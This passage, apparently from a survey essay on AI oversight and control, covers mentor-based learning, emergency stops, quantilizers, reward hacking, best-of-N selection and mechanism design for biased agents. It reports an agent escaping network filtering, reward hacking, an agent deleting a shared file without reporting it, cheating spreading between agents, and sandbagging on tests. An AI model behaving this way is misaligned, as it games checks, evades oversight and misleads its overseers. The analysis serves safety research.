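All of these guarantees depend on somebody who can recognise danger. In Plaut and colleagues' model, if the mentor has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner with zero regret has the same chance. Their examples include a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle, and it is reasonable to expect both to know what to do.

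The payments company is in a worse position, because its engineers can't tell by reading a change whether it is safe. Suppose each answer from an engineer acting as mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the company. Even if the learner asks about every change, the company has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 changes. A more capable learner may also propose designs that nobody has tried. The distance rule sends those designs to the mentor, but they are the ones the mentor is least likely to understand.

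Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Their bounds also include rates, so a designer whose mentor will eventually fail can still limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe. Their advice is sensible, but it would rule out many of the uses for which people want an AI system more capable than themselves.

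An engineer acting as mentor can often stay safe by rejecting any change they don't understand, and the learner will copy the rejection. The company then gives up every improvement its engineers can't understand, and it is still at risk when rejection is itself dangerous, as with an urgent security fix. Kosoy's result doesn't remove this limit, because it requires the mentor to take the best action at least occasionally, and an engineer who rejects every unfamiliar design never demonstrates that one is safe.

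Christiano would strengthen the judge instead. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano proposes that a team of humans and AI systems, more competent than the system in training, judge its actions. The team would also have to find out what the system knows about its own actions, which is roughly what Christiano calls the informed oversight problem. This is the most promising approach for a designer who wants the benefits of superior ability, but the AI systems on the team must already be trustworthy. A designer could also keep the system in training close to behaviour that people already trust, so that there are fewer unfamiliar actions to judge.

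The theorems also assume that the learner follows the rule for asking. An adviser whose vendor earns $5,000 for each shipped change would have a reason to make an unfamiliar change look routine. The company would need to test for unfamiliarity itself, using information the adviser can't alter.

### How much a fast stop protects

Another approach is to interrupt mistakes before they become irreversible. In November 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards for models from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. One of OpenAI's tools is a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the system itself goes down.

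The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model, which may be long after the harm began. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident that September in which an agent in training got through a gap in network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. Training should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and employees shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

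Suppose an agent with the same head start were copying the payments company's customer records at 1,000 per second. On the September timetable, it would copy about 9.7 million. If staff had decided to stop it as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and the stop had taken 35 seconds, it would have copied 935,000. An instant stop would have reduced that number by only 35,000, or less than 4%, while faster detection would have reduced it far more.

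A fast stop is therefore valuable when harm builds up over minutes or hours and somebody notices it. It can't recall a file that the agent has already sent, or restore a database that the agent has deleted along with its backups. It also can't prevent a faulty code change from exposing records six weeks later, because the code keeps running after the model that wrote it has stopped. In the low-stakes bound, stopping sooner can reduce the number of bad decisions before a correction, but it doesn't reduce the maximum loss from one decision. Any single action that could ruin the company has to be checked before the agent takes it.

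## Limiting how hard a flawed reward is optimised

A designer who can't check every action can still keep an agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Suppose the payments company trains a coding agent to write its software changes, and scores each change between 0 and 1 for passing tests and running fast. The score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, and it ignores whether a change will expose customer records. An agent that searches hard for high scores may find changes that score well but do serious damage. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learned the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximised its score by circling over a single boost instead of finishing the race.

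The company is unlikely to get the score exactly right, even if it tries to repair it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem that, under mild conditions, reward hacking is inevitable whenever an agent can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction. Some change in behaviour will raise an imperfect score while lowering the true value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers specifying a safe reward for a coding agent outcome by outcome. A sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes, and describing just one might take terabytes. The company can instead accept that the score is flawed and limit how hard the agent optimises it.

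### The robust reward problem

Carey calls the designer's task a *robust reward problem*. Let U(a) be the proxy score of action a, and let C(a) be its *hidden cost*, the amount by which the score overstates the action's true value. The designer knows U but not C. It also has a *base distribution* D, a trusted source of ordinary actions, such as the changes the company's own programmers would write. The designer assumes only that these ordinary actions have a low hidden cost on average:

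Σₐ D(a) C(a) ≤ k.

The company may forget to include a requirement in the score, but its programmers should mostly follow it anyway. Without some assumption like this, an adversary could assign an enormous hidden loss to whatever the agent did.

The designer then chooses a rule S, which gives a probability to each action, to maximise the average of U − C for the worst C that the assumption allows. Suppose for now that C is never negative, so no action is better than its score.

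### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a solution called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with the same relative frequencies as in the base distribution. With q = 0.1, it chooses among the best-scoring 10% of the changes that programmers would write. With q = 1, it imitates the programmers. As q approaches zero, it approaches full optimisation among the actions they might take.

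The limit on hidden cost has a short proof. A quantilizer discards the actions below the cut-off and scales up the rest by 1/q, so the probability Q(a) that it picks action a is never more than D(a)/q. Therefore

Σₐ Q(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ D(a) C(a) ≤ k/q.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the programmers' changes exposes customer records, at a cost of $5 million, so that k is $500. With q = 0.1, the average hidden cost is at most $5,000 per change, and the chance of a leak is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds however clever the agent is, because it can't take any action with more than ten times the action's ordinary probability. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the same property answers an objection to agents that merely aim for a good enough result. Such an agent might build a second system that optimises without restraint, because that is an effective way to reach its goal, whereas a quantilizer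 rarely does so if people rarely do.

No rule with the same average score as a quantilizer can guarantee a lower hidden cost. Suppose a rule makes some action a t times as likely as it is in the base distribution D. An adversary can put all the hidden cost on that action by setting C(a) = k/D(a). The base distribution's average hidden cost is then still k, but the rule's is tk. A rule that guarantees an average hidden cost of at most k/q therefore can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q. The highest-scoring rule within that limit multiplies the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by 1/q, from the best down, until they sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. If a rule ever takes an action that the base distribution never takes, its hidden cost has no upper limit.

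### A worked example

Suppose the programmers' changes have proxy scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k is 0.02 on the same scale. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

The slope of this expression in q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero at q = √(2k) = 0.2.

| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Most hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
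|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |
| Approaching 0 (full optimisation) | Approaching 1 | No limit | No lower limit |

Moving from imitation to the top fifth brings most of the gain in proxy score, adding 0.40 to the score and 0.08 to the possible hidden loss. Moving from the top fifth to the top hundredth adds less than 0.10 to the score but 1.90 to the possible hidden loss.

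The result depends on knowing k. If k is really 0.1 instead of 0.02, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 guarantees 0.40, the same as imitation. Rare disasters make k hard to estimate. If 1 change in 10,000 causes a leak, a sample of 1,000 past changes has a 90% chance of containing no leak, in which case the company would conclude that its programmers' hidden costs were negligible.

### Successive actions

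The guarantee weakens quickly if an agent chooses many actions in a row this way. The quantilizer can multiply the probability of each step by 1/q, so a sequence of T actions can become (1/q)^T times as likely as in the base distribution. If k is now the average hidden cost of a whole sequence, the limit becomes k(1/q)^T. With q = 0.2 and k = 0.02, the limit is 0.1 for one action, 2.5 for three and about 195,000 for ten.

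The figure is this large because it covers hidden costs that depend on a combination of actions, as when ten edits are each harmless but together open a security hole. If each action instead has its own hidden cost, which averages at most k under the base distribution regardless of what came before, the total is at most Tk/q, or 1 for ten actions.

The designer can also apply the rule to whole plans. The agent generates complete sequences of actions like those a programmer might produce, scores them, and picks one at random from the top fifth, which brings the limit back to 0.1. To get the same limit step by step, a ten-step agent would need q = 0.85 at each step, so it could discard only the worst-scoring 15% of actions. The longer the task, the less the agent can optimise each step under the same limit.

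### When the assumption about hidden costs is wrong

The proof assumed that no action is better than its score. Carey examined what happens without that assumption.

If actions can have hidden gains of up to c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. This is because the demonstrations may look acceptable on average only when gains on most actions offset large losses on a few, and the quantilizer may pick those few. In the worked example, setting c = 0.05 raises the best q to 0.37 and lowers the guaranteed value from 0.80 to 0.68.

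If hidden gains have no limit but no hidden loss can exceed c, quantilizing is never the best choice. Full optimisation guarantees the top score minus c, imitation guarantees its usual 0.48, and every rule in between guarantees no more than the better of these two. In the example, full optimisation is better than imitation if c is below 0.52. When hidden gains are impossible, the quantilizer still guarantees 0.80, and full optimisation beats it only if c is below 0.2. A company that already limits the damage a bad change can do, for instance by running it in isolation, may therefore lower its guaranteed score by also restraining the agent.

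If gains and losses are both unbounded, only imitating the base distribution guarantees a limit on how far the average reward can fall below the base distribution's. Any other rule makes at least one action more likely than it is under the base distribution, and another less likely. An adversary can add a huge loss to the first action and a gain to the second that keeps the base distribution's average unchanged. The rule's average then falls as far as the adversary likes.

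Precautions that the reward doesn't count can produce hidden gains. The company's programmers sometimes stop to check that a backup works, which adds nothing to the score but may save the database later. A quantilizer would tend to drop the check because changes without it score better. Taylor's assumption therefore suits a narrow job, such as speeding up a function whose output the company can test, better than general responsibility for the system.

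Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, using recordings of people playing. In each, an agent that optimised the proxy got a high score by doing something useless:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy was distance to the right, and the agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, the proxy was forward lean, and the agent leaned until it fell over.
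- In Video Pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely.

The quantilizers did better than the optimisers in all three environments. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat pure imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theorem applied only in Video Pinball, where the bumper trick could only lower the true value. However, the theorem concerns an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were neural networks that approximated one using 380 to 3,835 recordings.

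*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies a similar idea to an agent whose reward sensor gives false readings in some states. The agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, then picks one at random and stays there. If 10 of 1,000 listed states are corrupt, it has a 1% chance of settling in a corrupt state, whereas an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may go straight to one.

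### Penalties and best-of-N selection

Developers usually restrain language models in other ways. One method subtracts a penalty from the reward during training, in proportion to the model's *KL divergence* from a reference model. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. If the reward is R and the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives output y a probability proportional to

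π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀ is the reference model, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. Each output's probability rises smoothly with its reward, whereas a quantilizer has a sharp cut-off.

*Best-of-N* selection needs no further training. The model generates N answers, and the user gets the one that a reward model scores highest. An answer can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so selection makes it at most N times as likely as in a single sample. The average hidden cost is therefore at most Nk.

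All of these rules have a worst case in the worked example. The table gives each its best setting.

| Rule | Setting | Largest increase in any probability | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 1 time | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.145 | 6.9 times | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Best-of-N | N = 6 | 6 times | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.2 | 5 times | 0.90 | 0.80 |

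The familiar methods come fairly close to the optimum here, but the KL penalty does so only because no score can exceed 1. The penalty limits the average logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes its actions, which doesn't limit the increase for any single action. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time on an action that the reference model takes once in a trillion times, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its KL divergence is only 0.22, compared with 1.61 for the quantilizer, yet it takes that action ten billion times as often as the reference model does. If the reward model mistakenly gives the action a score of a million, the average reward rises by 10,000.

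Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this problem arises when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough. Some policies then get arbitrarily high reward without being more useful than the reference model. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes policies more useful. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models that appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

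The reference model may also be less trustworthy than the people it learned from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses a reference model that predicts what a trusted person would do. If the predictor is unsure about that person, it has to assign some probability to actions the person would never take. The paper proves that a KL limit relative to such a predictor can't reliably control an advanced agent. Current systems are too weak to show the full failure, but a fine-tuning experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice. A quantilizer built on a learned model has the same problem, because the relevant k is the model's average hidden cost, which may be much higher than the programmers'.

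### Pessimistic scores

As N grows, best-of-N often improves answers at first and then makes them worse, because a larger sample contains more unusual answers that the reward model overrates. A *pessimistic* designer subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each score, so an answer has to be both promising and familiar to be chosen.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a version for language models. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it has seen, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The selector then maximises

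reward − λ × prediction error.

They generated up to 512 answers per question with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 harder ones, and BigBench-Hard varied reasoning tasks. The network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. Each cell gives the percentage correct at the best N, then at N = 512.

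| Question set | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A similar detector that used random features instead of the reward model's own scored 74.9% at N = 512, against 81.0% for the original at the same penalty strength.

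On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The method then just chooses the most typical answer, which is safe if typical answers are good but misses unusual answers that are better. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting, under assumptions they call somewhat strong. Their experiments also used a fixed generator, whereas an agent trained against the penalty could learn to make its exploits look ordinary.

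Adding random noise to the scores is a cruder way to limit optimisation. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a noisy rule designed to protect the privacy of the reward model's training data. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the overestimate from ordinary best-of-N keeps growing with N, whereas the noisy rule's overestimate approaches a finite limit. However, the noisy rule sometimes passes over the best-scoring answer even when the score is right.

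### Safety filters under selection

A company might instead filter out dangerous changes before choosing the one with the highest score. Choosing by score can undo much of this protection. Suppose 1% of the changes the agent generates are flawed but pass the filter, and these score higher than any sound change. If the agent generates 100 changes and the company ships the highest-scoring one that passes, the chance of shipping a flawed change is 63%. With 500 changes, the chance is 99%.

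Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that the chance of selecting an unsafe output approaches 1 as N grows if the unsafe outputs that pass the filter have a heavier upper tail of scores than the safe ones. This holds even if not every unsafe output scores highly, and even if the filter and the reward model are both very accurate on average. In their toy simulation, 1% of candidates were unsafe but passed the filter, and their scores were noisier than those of the safe ones. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

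The effect was much smaller in their test with language models. They used Qwen2.5-7B to generate 256 responses to each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite then classified the selected response as safe or unsafe.

| Selection from responses that passed the filter | Unsafe selections |
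|---|---|
| One candidate | 9.1% |
| Best of 256, ranked by Beaver | 13.4% |
| Best of 256, ranked by Skywork, another reward model | 6.8% |

The candidates and the filter were the same in each case, so the difference between the last two rows comes entirely from how the reward models rank safe and unsafe responses. A designer can't tell from a filter's error rate alone how safe the whole procedure will be. The favourable result with Skywork may not hold at a larger N, because selection could reach a part of the tail where unsafe responses score highest.

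Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit, independent of N, on the chance of an unsafe selection by rules that stay close to the distribution of filtered responses. If 1% of filtered responses are unsafe, and a rule makes the responses it picks five times as likely on average as they were in that distribution, the chance is at most 21%. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 meets the same condition, but its chance is at most 5% because it makes no response more than five times as likely. Neither rule can remove unsafe responses that the filter has let through. When Wachi and colleagues tested a regularised rule with Skywork, 8.7% of its selections were unsafe, more than with plain best-of-256.

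The analysis covers only candidates that the model generates independently. An agent that revises its work after seeing the scores could steer towards the filter's mistakes, and the theorems don't quantify how much worse the results would be.

### How far a policy has to move

These limits all restrict how far behaviour can move from a reference. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, examines how much protection this gives. If the score's errors span a range of width M, a policy at KL divergence d from the base policy can change its average error by at most M√(d/2). When M is 1, raising the average overstatement by 0.1 therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.02. This is very little, since choosing the better of two answers can already produce a divergence of up to 0.19. Choosing the best of 20 can produce enough divergence for the bound to exceed M, at which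 point it rules nothing out.

The direction in which a policy moves also matters more than how far it moves. In Wahi's three-output example, one policy moves by 0.280 and its overstatement falls from 0.33 to 0.15. Another moves by only 0.013, but its overstatement rises to 0.40 because it moves towards the output whose score is too high.

Wahi then calculates exactly what happens with five possible outputs and two flawed scores. No language model is involved.

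| Output | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base distribution has an average true value of 0.31. Score A overrates two rare outputs, so optimising for it raises true value at first and then lowers it. With best-of-N, the average peaks at 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as N grows. With a KL penalty, it peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 averages 0.79, because it selects output c four fifths of the time.

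Score B overrates the most common output, so both of Wahi's methods make results worse from the start. The quantilizer does worst, because the top fifth consists entirely of output a and has a true value of zero. Its theorem still holds but is useless here. Overrated outputs contribute 0.45 to the base distribution's average under score B, compared with 0.02 under score A, so the limit k/q for score B is 2.25, which is more than the whole scale. Limiting optimisation protects against exploits that are rare in ordinary behaviour, but not against mistakes that people or models already make often.

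The exploit can also be a small change of wording. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic revision of a model's prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

### Reward hacking in late 2026

Leading models differ widely in how often they exploit a flawed score. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December. Its reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario,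 an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

A low rate of reward hacking in such a test is good news, but it is not a worst-case limit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against pooling these rates into one figure, because they depend on the task and the software around the model. They also depend on training. The survey cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the concern that cheating even on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings.

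Agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat after seeing others do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Rejection helped only partly, since 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

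Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on new problems. On a new task with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results give a designer who relies on a base distribution a reason to control where it comes from. If the payments company used its coding agents' recent work as the trusted source, one accepted cheat could make cheating normal in that source. The average hidden cost k would then rise even if the score and q stayed the same, and the old guarantee would no longer apply.

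## Reward schemes that aim for the best possible outcome

A quantilizer limits harm by giving up part of an agent's ability. An ambitious design aims to keep that ability by changing the rewards until the agent's best choice is also the designer's. Bergemann and colleagues developed a framework for doing this with an AI agent whose aims and abilities are unknown.

### Agents that can hide their abilities

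In the framework, an agent's *type* consists of its aims, the actions it can carry out, its beliefs and the quality of the information it will receive. The designer first commits to a mechanism. The agent then makes a report, which may be an answer to a question, a test score or a track record. The mechanism responds with a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards. Finally, the agent learns something about the case at hand and acts.

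An agent can lie about its abilities only by understating them, so more capable types can imitate less capable ones but not the reverse. For example, an agent that can find a certain kind of security flaw can fail a test for it on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but an agent that can't find the flaw has no way to pass.

The *revelation principle* simplifies the designer's search. If the designer can get an outcome from any mechanism, it can also get it from one that asks for the agent's type and makes honesty and obedience the agent's best strategy. To build this new mechanism, the designer works out what each type would do in the original and does that on the agent's behalf. An agent that gained by lying to the new mechanism could have gained in the original by imitating another type. The rewards have to deter lying and disobedience in combination, because an agent might get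 lenient rules by understating its ability and then use the ability it had hidden.

### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Suppose a payments company has a coding agent that learns whether a software change is sound or faulty. The company wants the agent to ship sound changes and hold faulty ones, but it can't tell which are which. It can reward the agent for holding a change, but the agent has its own reasons for shipping.

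| Agent's gain from shipping a sound change | Gain from shipping a faulty one | Rewards for holding that work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | Anything from 5 to 8 |
| 5 | 5 | Exactly 5 |
| 5 | 8 | None |

The reward for holding a change must be larger than the agent's gain from shipping faulty changes, so that it holds them, but smaller than its gain from shipping sound ones, so that it still ships those. No reward meets both requirements in the last row, so rewards that depend only on an agent's actions can't correct an agent that prefers sabotage to honest work.

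The general condition extends this test to any number of cases arranged in a closed loop, with the agent taking in each case the action meant for the next one. The agent still takes the same actions overall, so its total reward stays the same and only its own gains and losses differ. If any loop gives the agent a net gain, no schedule of rewards can produce the desired behaviour.

Bergemann and colleagues add a similar test for reports. Its loop runs from type to type and includes only lies that each type can tell. Together, the two tests identify exactly which policies the designer can implement with rewards for actions. A computer can efficiently check whether a given policy passes, but finding the best policy is harder.

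### Permissions that depend on test results

Most of their examples use one simple setting. An unknown quantity θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, describes what the situation requires. The agent observes θ and chooses an action a. The designer loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the agent's bias.

Suppose the payments company should add θ thousand servers before a busy day. An agent with b = 0.2 always wants it to add 200 too many. If a squared error of 1 costs $1 million, an error of 200 servers costs $40,000.

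If the company knows the bias, it can reduce its loss by capping the number of servers. The best cap equals the average need on the days when the agent reaches it. An agent with bias b reaches a cap c whenever θ is above c − b, and the average need on those days is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. For a bias of 200, the best cap is 800 servers, and the expected loss falls from $40,000 to about $29,300.

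Now suppose the company might have a weaker agent, which can add at most 800 servers, or a stronger one, which can add 1,000. The company tests the agent's ability but can't observe its bias directly.

| Which agent is more biased | Biases (weaker, stronger) | Best caps if the company knew the type | Best caps when it relies on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 400, 100 | 600, 900 | 600, 900 |
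| Stronger | 100, 400 | 800, 600 | 708, 708 |

In the first row, the stronger agent has no reason to sandbag, because failing the test would lower its cap. The weaker agent would like the higher cap but can't pass the test. The company does as well as it would if it knew the agent's type, although it still loses something because of bias.

In the second row, caps of 800 and 600 would reward the stronger agent for failing the test. The cap must never fall as measured ability rises, so the company does best by giving both agents the same cap, and the test makes no difference. If both types are equally likely, the best common cap is 708 servers, and the average loss is about 11% higher than if the company knew the agent's type. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities, and find that the best policy merges only some of the caps when bias rises with ability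 and then falls.

Test results also don't help if every agent can take every action and only the bias is uncertain. If the possible biases are moderate, a single cap at 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias does at least as well as any menu of permissions. If the bias is 100 or 300 with equal probability, the cap is 776 servers and the loss is about $33,200, which is $3,900 more than with a known bias of 200.

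Understanding the agent better is worth more when its average bias is lower, because the company then gives it more freedom. When the average bias is large, uncertainty about the agent can even lower the loss, because the cap restrains the most biased agents while the least biased ones use their freedom well.

### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Rewards can correct a bias that a cap only contains. If the company charges the agent 2k for each unit of a, the agent's payoff is

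−(a − θ − b)² − 2ka,

which is highest at a = θ + b − k. Setting k = b makes the agent choose θ every time. The company has to know b, but it doesn't have to know how many servers it needs.

A weaker AI system might supply that knowledge. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a monitor learns the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but doesn't know θ and can't do the job itself. The monitor also has its own bias, w. If it rejects the agent, the company adds 500 servers regardless of need. The table shows the company's expected loss when the monitor wants 100 servers too many.

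| What the monitor may choose | Strong agent has no bias | Strong agent has a bias of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject the agent | $0 | $90,000 |
| Which actions to permit | $2,700 | $63,300 |
| Any schedule of rewards | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A monitor with full control over rewards replaces the agent's bias with its own. The company should grant that control only if the agent has more than about a 12% chance of being biased. If the chance is below about 9%, simple approval is best.

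The company can do better by letting the monitor choose only from a carefully designed menu:

1. The monitor reports a bias b̂ for the strong agent.
2. The agent may add between 0 and 1,000 servers and pays a charge of 2b̂ per unit.
3. The agent may instead add 1,800 servers or remove 800. Either choice earns it a bonus of 0.64 on top of the usual charge or credit.
4. The company prohibits everything else.

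The bonus is 0.8², which is exactly enough to compensate an agent for adding 1,800 servers when its ideal is 1,000. An agent therefore accepts the bonus if it wants to add more than 1,000 servers and refuses if it wants to add fewer. If the monitor reports honestly, the agent's ideal is θ, so it essentially never takes either extreme action. A dishonest monitor leaves some bias in place, which on some days pushes the agent's ideal outside the normal range.

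| Reported bias (true bias 300) | What the agent does | Monitor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Adds exactly what is needed | $10,000 |
| 290 | Adds 10 too many, but adds 1,800 on 1% of days | $13,000 |
| 200 | Adds 100 too many, but adds 1,800 on 10% of days | $56,300 |

The monitor wants 100 extra servers, so it would report 200 if the extreme actions weren't available. When they are available, honest reporting is its best choice and the company achieves the first best. The option to remove 800 servers deters a monitor with the opposite bias. The company needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. If that limit is 100 servers, any upper extreme above about 1,558 works.

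The proof assumes that the monitor knows the bias b exactly. If an honest monitor misjudges it by 20 servers in either direction, the company loses about $13,500, because the agent takes an extreme action on 2% of days. With the same errors, a monitor free to choose any rewards would cost the company $10,400 on average. The menu that is optimal in theory could therefore be the worse choice when the monitor is slightly inaccurate.

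### Agents that report on each other

If several agents have related information, the company can score each one on how well its report predicts the others' reports. Suppose two agents review a software change that has a 50% chance of being sound. Neither finds anything wrong with a sound change, but if the change is faulty, exactly one of them, chosen at random, finds the flaw. The company wants to ship only sound changes, but both agents would rather approve everything.

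An agent that finds nothing should believe there is a 2/3 chance that the other also found nothing. An agent that finds the flaw knows that the other found nothing. The company converts each report into the corresponding belief and applies a quadratic scoring rule, using the other agent's report as the outcome.

| Agent's report | Score if the other reports "clean" | Score if the other reports "flaw" |
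|---|---|---|
| "Clean" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Flaw" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing expects a reward of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. An agent that found the flaw expects 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. The company also subtracts each agent's private gain from approval, and it prohibits approval unless both reports are clean. Honesty is then best for each agent, and the company always makes the right decision.

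Bergemann and colleagues prove that this method can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, provided no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs about the others and the designer knows what each type believes. They also cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in which training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost through deceptive fine-tuning. A separate expert model supplied the beliefs in those experiments.

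### Rewards that depend on another agent's action

Agents with opposing biases can discipline each other without making any reports. Suppose two agents each manage a data centre, and both centres need the same number of servers. One agent wants 200 too many and the other wants 200 too few. The company knows that these biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are.

The company can penalise disagreement by subtracting 4.5(a₂ − a₁)² from each agent's payoff. Each agent then moves towards the other until the loss from moving further would exceed the reduction in the penalty. This reduces their errors from 200 servers to 20. A penalty eleven times as large reduces the errors to 2, and the company can make them as small as it likes by increasing the penalty further.

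The general scheme works for any known relationship between the two agents' biases in which one falls as the other rises and both are zero together. The gap between the agents' actions gives the difference between their biases, and the known relationship then gives each bias. The reward uses this to cancel both. The agents act at the same time, and there is only one equilibrium. A simple penalty for disagreement is enough when the biases are equal and opposite. Otherwise, the agents might agree on the wrong number, so the formula has to correct for their average bias.

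### Competing advisers

A company may not be able to set the advisers' rewards at all. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that competition can still make biased advisers as useful as an unbiased one. They require the user's interests to be close to a weighted average of the advisers' interests:

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every action a and state of the world y.

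Here u is the user's benefit, Uᵢ is adviser i's, the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

Suppose the payments company must buy one of three databases, and each vendor supplies an AI adviser. Each adviser values the company's benefit dollar for dollar, but also gains $300,000 if the company buys its own vendor's product. The advisers' average valuation of each database is therefore the company's benefit plus $100,000. The added $100,000 is the same for all three databases, so the condition holds exactly, even though every adviser is badly biased.

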